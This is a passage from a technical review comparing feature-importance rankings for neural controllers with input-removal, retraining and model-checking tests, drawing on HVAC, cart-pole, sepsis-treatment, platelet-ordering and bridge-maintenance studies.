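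Literature searches found no published study that applied Gini importance, permutation importance and Integrated Gradients to one controller, with the Gini scores taken from a surrogate tree. The power-grid study described earlier comes close. It reports Gini scores for the tree and permutation scores for both the tree and the network, but no Integrated Gradients scores for the network.

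## Which ranking predicts what happens when an input is removed?

None of the three measures reliably predicts what happens when an input is removed. The result depends on how the engineer removes the input and how the system responds over time. Removing an input and measuring the change in the controller's actions or return can still settle a disagreement between two rankings if the test matches the claim in dispute.

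### Three ways to remove an input

The simplest test replaces an input's real reading with a constant, such as its average over the visited states. Cheng and colleagues also describe the reverse test, which removes the inputs that a ranking places last and checks whether performance barely changes. This can expose redundancy. For example, the three identical speed sensors each had a permutation importance of zero, but removing all three would disable the controller. A fair comparison of two rankings removes the same number of inputs under each.

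Another test, often called pruning, zeroes the weights that connect one input to the network's first layer. That layer sums its weighted inputs, so pruning an input has the same effect as setting it to zero. Zero is an ordinary reading if the software subtracts each input's average beforehand, but otherwise it may be an extreme one, such as the level of an empty tank.

Both tests can fail if the output has levelled off. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) replaces the highest-ranked inputs with their means and warns that a very confident model's output barely changes, even if those inputs matter. Comparing logits instead of probabilities reduces this problem. The paper's score is one minus the relative change in output, so a score near 1 means that removal had little effect, although the paper describes this as a noticeable effect.

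Retraining without the input, as in the battery study, shows whether the task requires the input, but not whether the existing policy uses it. If a policy reads only one of two identical sensors, holding that sensor constant makes the policy fail, but a policy retrained without that sensor can read the other.

### How feedback changes the order

Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank at a target level. Its two inputs are the level, in centimetres above the target, and the measured inflow, which is randomly 1 cm per step above or below normal. Seepage that no sensor measures adds 0.1 cm per step. At each step, the controller raises the pump's outflow above normal by the measured extra inflow plus half the excess level. The level settles 0.2 cm above the target, where half the excess level equals the 0.1 cm of seepage.

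| Input removed | Replacement | Average change in action in recorded states | Level in closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured inflow | 0 | 1 cm per step | Within 2.2 cm of the target |
| Level | 0 | 0.1 cm per step | 50 cm above the target after 500 steps |
| Level | 0.2 cm, its average | 0 | 0.2 cm above the target |

Losing the inflow reading changes the action ten times as much as losing the level reading, but it does much less harm. A wrong action changes the level, and the controller corrects half of the error at the next step. Without the level reading, nothing corrects the seepage, so the water keeps rising.

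All three importance measures fail to predict the effect of removing the level. They give it a score of zero because good control holds it constant in the recorded states. For Integrated Gradients, this assumes the baseline is the average state.

The effect of removing an input also depends on the value that replaces it. If the controller receives the average level instead of the sensor reading, the pump removes exactly as much water as seeps in, so losing the sensor has no effect until the seepage changes. If the seepage doubled, the level would rise by 0.1 cm per step. A removal test should therefore include the disturbances the controller is meant to handle.

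A controller retrained without the inflow reading could remove all of the excess level at every step, which would keep the water within 1.1 cm of the target. So half of the old controller's 2.2 cm error came from its settings rather than the missing information.

### A ventilation controller with nine of its 37 inputs

In the TU Wien thesis *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Stieger (2025) tried to reduce the number of sensors needed by a neural controller for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. The controller runs a simulated four-zone building by selecting an operating strategy and nine setpoints: the temperature and humidity of each zone and the share of fresh air.

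Stieger ranked the 37 inputs with Integrated Gradients and with importance scores from two surrogate trees, one for the setpoints and one for the strategy. The Integrated Gradients attributions were summed over the controller's whole learning process, so they partly describe earlier versions of it. The trees had up to six levels and were trained on two years of recorded operation.

Carbon dioxide dominated both rankings, probably because it indicates whether people are in the building. The rankings agreed less about individual sensors. Carbon dioxide in zone 2 ranked first under Integrated Gradients but was not in the trees' top ten. The two top-ten lists shared four inputs, all carbon dioxide readings, while two random lists would share 2.7 on average. These readings tend to rise and fall together, so scoring them as a group would be safer than scoring each one separately.

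Stieger then kept the nine most important sensors and replaced every other input with its average over seven years. Stieger could not retrain the controller without access to the simulator. Going from 37 inputs to nine is a reduction of 76%, which the thesis reports as more than 70%. The thesis does not name the nine sensors or explain how the two rankings determined the choice. The table compares the reduced controller and the surrogate trees with the original controller over the final year.

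| | Network with nine real inputs | Surrogate trees with all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same strategy as the original | 97% | 90% |
| Average error in temperature setpoints | 0.75 °C | 0.78 °C |
| Average error in humidity setpoints | 3.43 points | 3.88 points |
| Average error in share of fresh air | 4 points | 12 points |

The reduced network's errors were lower than the trees' on average, but larger for six of the nine setpoints. The thesis describes them as consistently lower, which is true only of the averages.

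The 97% match suggests that the other 28 inputs rarely affected the choice of strategy. But as with the power-grid tree, a controller that always chose the most common strategy might also score well. Stieger did not try nine other sensors either, so the result doesn't show which ranking was better.

*How Many Sensors are Necessary?* (Stieger, Stippel and colleagues, 2025) presents this approach as a way to remove sensors without compromising performance. The test in the thesis supports a narrower claim, because it measured the controller's outputs on recorded data, not energy use or comfort. Slightly wrong setpoints could make little difference, or they could gradually move the building into conditions missing from the recordings.

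### Retraining without the lowest-ranked inputs

Stieger could retrain controllers for two standard tasks. The thesis compares tree importance with "input × gradient", which multiplies each input by the network's gradient. This is a rough, single-point version of Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. The two methods ranked the cart-pole inputs as follows.

| Rank | Surrogate tree | Input × gradient |
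|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pole's angular velocity | Cart position |
| 2 | Pole's angle | Pole's angular velocity |
| 3 | Cart velocity | Cart velocity |
| 4 | Cart position | Pole's angle |

Stieger then trained new networks without the lowest-ranked input, using two training methods, DQN and PPO. Without cart position, the new networks did slightly better than networks with all four inputs, although the difference was within the margin of error. Without the pole's angle, the DQN networks failed to learn the task, but the PPO networks almost always solved it, so the task was still possible without the angle.

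Stieger suggests that the gradient-based ranking for cart-pole might be flawed, but retraining without cart position cannot establish this. Although new networks can manage without that input, the original networks may have relied on it to stay near the centre of the track, a possible explanation that the thesis also offers. A better test would be to run the original networks with cart position held at zero.

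On Lunar Lander, the gradient-based ranking predicted the effect of removing inputs better than the tree's ranking did. It placed the two leg sensors last, and new networks trained without them scored higher than those trained on any other reduced set. The tree's ranking placed the right leg sensor and horizontal position last. Removing those two cut the score to about 0.4, on a scale where 2 means both training methods solved every episode. New networks can therefore land without leg sensors, whether or not the original networks used them.

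Adding the two sets of scores gave the best results overall. Across both tasks, new networks solved 67.8% of episodes when inputs were removed using the combined ranking, compared with 58.2% for the gradient-based ranking and 45.4% for the tree's ranking. On cart-pole, the tree's ranking alone did slightly better than the combination. Stieger recommends the combination, which seems a sensible precaution when designing a new controller, but two tasks are little evidence for a general rule.

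### Calculating the effect on outcomes exactly

Running a controller with an input removed only gives an estimate of the effect, because results vary between episodes. Probabilistic model checking can calculate the effect exactly if the system has a manageable number of states and known transition probabilities. The software follows the policy to every state it can reach, then calculates the probability of an outcome. An engineer can repeat the calculation after removing each input in turn.

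*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* applies this to the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its patient model has 717 states and is built from about 17,000 patient records. At each step, a neural policy receives 47 inputs and chooses one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. In this model, 87.51% of patients survive under the trained policy, which is the highest rate possible, and 63.3% survive under the worst possible policy.

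Pruning and permutation importance both identified the amount of fluid given over the previous four hours as the most important input. Pruning it reduced survival the most, and permutation importance ranked it first in 93.4% of states. The study concludes that the policy may mainly continue or adjust the previous dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, a weakness that the survival figure alone would not show.

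The agreement is good evidence that the policy relies on the previous dose, but weaker evidence of how. With so few possible states, the network could use the previous dose mainly to tell one state from another. Raising only this input and checking whether the recommended dose also rises would test the study's explanation more directly. Survival can fall by at most 24.2 percentage points in this model, so pruning may also give similar scores to inputs whose removal is disastrous.

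*COOL-MC* (2026) uses the same software to study blood-platelet ordering, and shows that the ranking of inputs can depend on which outcome is considered. Its policy uses the weekday, the stock of each age and the pending order to decide how many units to order. Over 200 steps, the policy has a 2.9% chance of running out of platelets and a 1.05% chance of filling the store. The table shows the relative change in each probability after pruning one input.

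| Input pruned | Chance of running out | Chance of filling the store |
|---|---|---|
| Freshest stock | +1,048% | −3% |
| Second-freshest stock | +883% | +22% |
| Oldest stock | down by at most 30% | +37% |
| Pending order | no change | no change |

Pruning the input for the freshest stock raises the chance of running out to about 33%. This is surprising because the pruned policy always gets zero for that input, which should make it order more. The network probably responds badly to input combinations that were absent from its training, so the score may reflect the choice of zero as much as the value of the information.

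Each order arrives before the next ordering decision, so the pending order may always be zero when the policy places an order. That would explain its zero scores more simply than the study's interpretation, which is that the policy can infer what it needs from the stock.

In the platelet study, a large change in action also had almost no effect on the outcome. The policy orders 14 units in 11.8% of the states it can reach. Replacing all of these with six-unit orders lowered the chance of running out from 2.9% to 2.87% and the chance of filling the store from 1.05% to 1.03%. The study suggests that those states had enough stock to make up for the smaller orders. But the 11.8% counts each state once, however often the policy visits it, so the effect may also be small because the policy rarely visits those states.

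*COOL-MC* (2026), a separate study of bridge maintenance, allows a comparison between a gradient ranking and the effects of changing the inputs. The policy divides a budget among three bridges over 20 years, and the chance that a bridge fails is 3.55%. The inputs ranked highest by average absolute gradient were the current year, the position in the four-year budget cycle and the condition of the first bridge.

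Replacing the year with the matching year of the final budget cycle raised the chance of failure to 7.54%. The policy probably does less maintenance near the end because failures after year 20 do not count. Rounding the first bridge's condition from ten levels to three had almost no effect on the chance of failure. These results fit the ranking, but the two changes were not the same size. The first shifted the year by up to 16 years, while the second shifted the condition by at most two points and still left the policy with a rough reading of it.

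The lowest-ranked input in the bridge study is a flag that marks whether the simulation has finished setting up. It never changes after the first step, but its average gradient was 0.64, compared with 2.53 for the year input. A gradient measures how the output would respond to a change in the input, even if that change never happens. Holding the flag at its usual value would have no effect after the first step.

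### Whether fidelity tests favour one family of methods

*XRL-Bench* also tests rankings by changing inputs, but it measures the policy's outputs rather than its return. Four of its environments have numerical inputs: cart-pole, Lunar Lander, Flappy Bird with 12 inputs, and the online basketball game Dunk City Dynasty with 520. Two tests set the highest- or lowest-ranked inputs to zero and measure how often the action stays the same. Two others add a little random noise to those inputs and measure how much the output for the chosen action changes. Each score summarises the results for every possible number of changed inputs.

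The table shows three of the four scores for cart-pole. The surrogate method fits an ensemble of trees to the policy's recorded actions and explains the ensemble with TreeSHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the policy's outputs for slightly altered copies of a state. Perturbation saliency blurs an input and measures how the policy's output changes.

| Method | Same action, top inputs set to zero (lower is better) | Output change, noise in top inputs (higher is better) | Output change, noise in bottom inputs (lower is better) |
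|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trees | 0.134 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.260 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| LIME | 0.613 | 0.646 | 0.329 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.556 | 0.411 | 0.569 |

The surrogate trees' ranking best predicted the effect of setting inputs to zero. With noise, however, their top-ranked inputs affected the output less than their bottom-ranked ones.

Each pair of tests suits some methods better than others. Adding small amounts of noise tests the slope of the output near the current state, which gradients measure and LIME approximates. Setting inputs to zero suits Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. It also suits the surrogate trees, because they learn to predict actions and the test counts changes in the action.

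The benchmark also tried two orders for each method, one by the score itself and one by its absolute value, and kept the better result. This favors methods that produce negative scores. Perturbation saliency and the related method SARFA produce only positive scores, so both orders are the same for them.

Integrated Gradients beat perturbation saliency and SARFA on cart-pole and Lunar Lander, which supports the paper's general conclusion that gradient-based methods beat perturbation-based ones. That conclusion does not hold on the basketball game, where LIME, which the paper counts as perturbation-based, beat Integrated Gradients on all four tests, and perturbation saliency and SARFA beat it on three. The paper's own surrogate method had the best result in seven of the eight tests that set inputs to zero.

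*XRL-Bench* does not include Gini importance or permutation importance. Literature searches found no later benchmark that compares these two measures with Integrated Gradients by measuring the policy's return after an input is removed.

### Changing the situation instead of the reading

Engineers often use a ranking to support a larger claim, for example that a car brakes because it has recognised an obstacle. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined claims of this kind about game-playing policies. The claims were based on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that seem to affect a network's output. They found that such explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They tested three kinds of saliency map on Atari games by asking what would happen if the situation were different, and concluded that the maps are better for exploring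 a policy than for explaining it.

The same approach works with numerical inputs. The engineer can move the obstacle in a simulator, so all the sensor readings change consistently, and check whether the car brakes at a different point. This avoids the impossible combinations that shuffling can create, but it doesn't isolate the effect of one input.

*Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into an importance score. The user supplies a diagram of which variables affect which others, and the method learns the strength of those effects from recorded data. It then changes one variable slightly, updates every variable that depends on it, and divides the change in the policy's action by the size of the original change.

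In a crop-irrigation example, humidity affects the policy's decision both directly and through the crop's weight. A method that counts both effects therefore gives humidity a higher score than a saliency method, which changes only the humidity input. The first method can also score rainfall, which the policy does not receive as an input.

In another example, a car accelerates towards an endpoint and must brake in time to stop there. The car's inputs include the distance travelled and the distance remaining, but the policy uses only the distance remaining. A saliency method gives the distance travelled a score of zero. Wang and colleagues give both distances the same peak score of 0.502, around when the car starts to brake.

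Their score is right for working out what the car would have done if it had travelled further, but it would mislead an engineer deciding which sensor to protect. If separate sensors measure the two distances, the car would brake at the same point even with the sensor for distance travelled broken.

The score also depends on the direction of an arrow in the diagram, which runs from the distance travelled (the cause) to the distance remaining (the effect). If the arrow were reversed, the distance travelled would score zero. Wang and colleagues assume the diagram is known and acknowledge that errors in the learned relationships would bias the scores.
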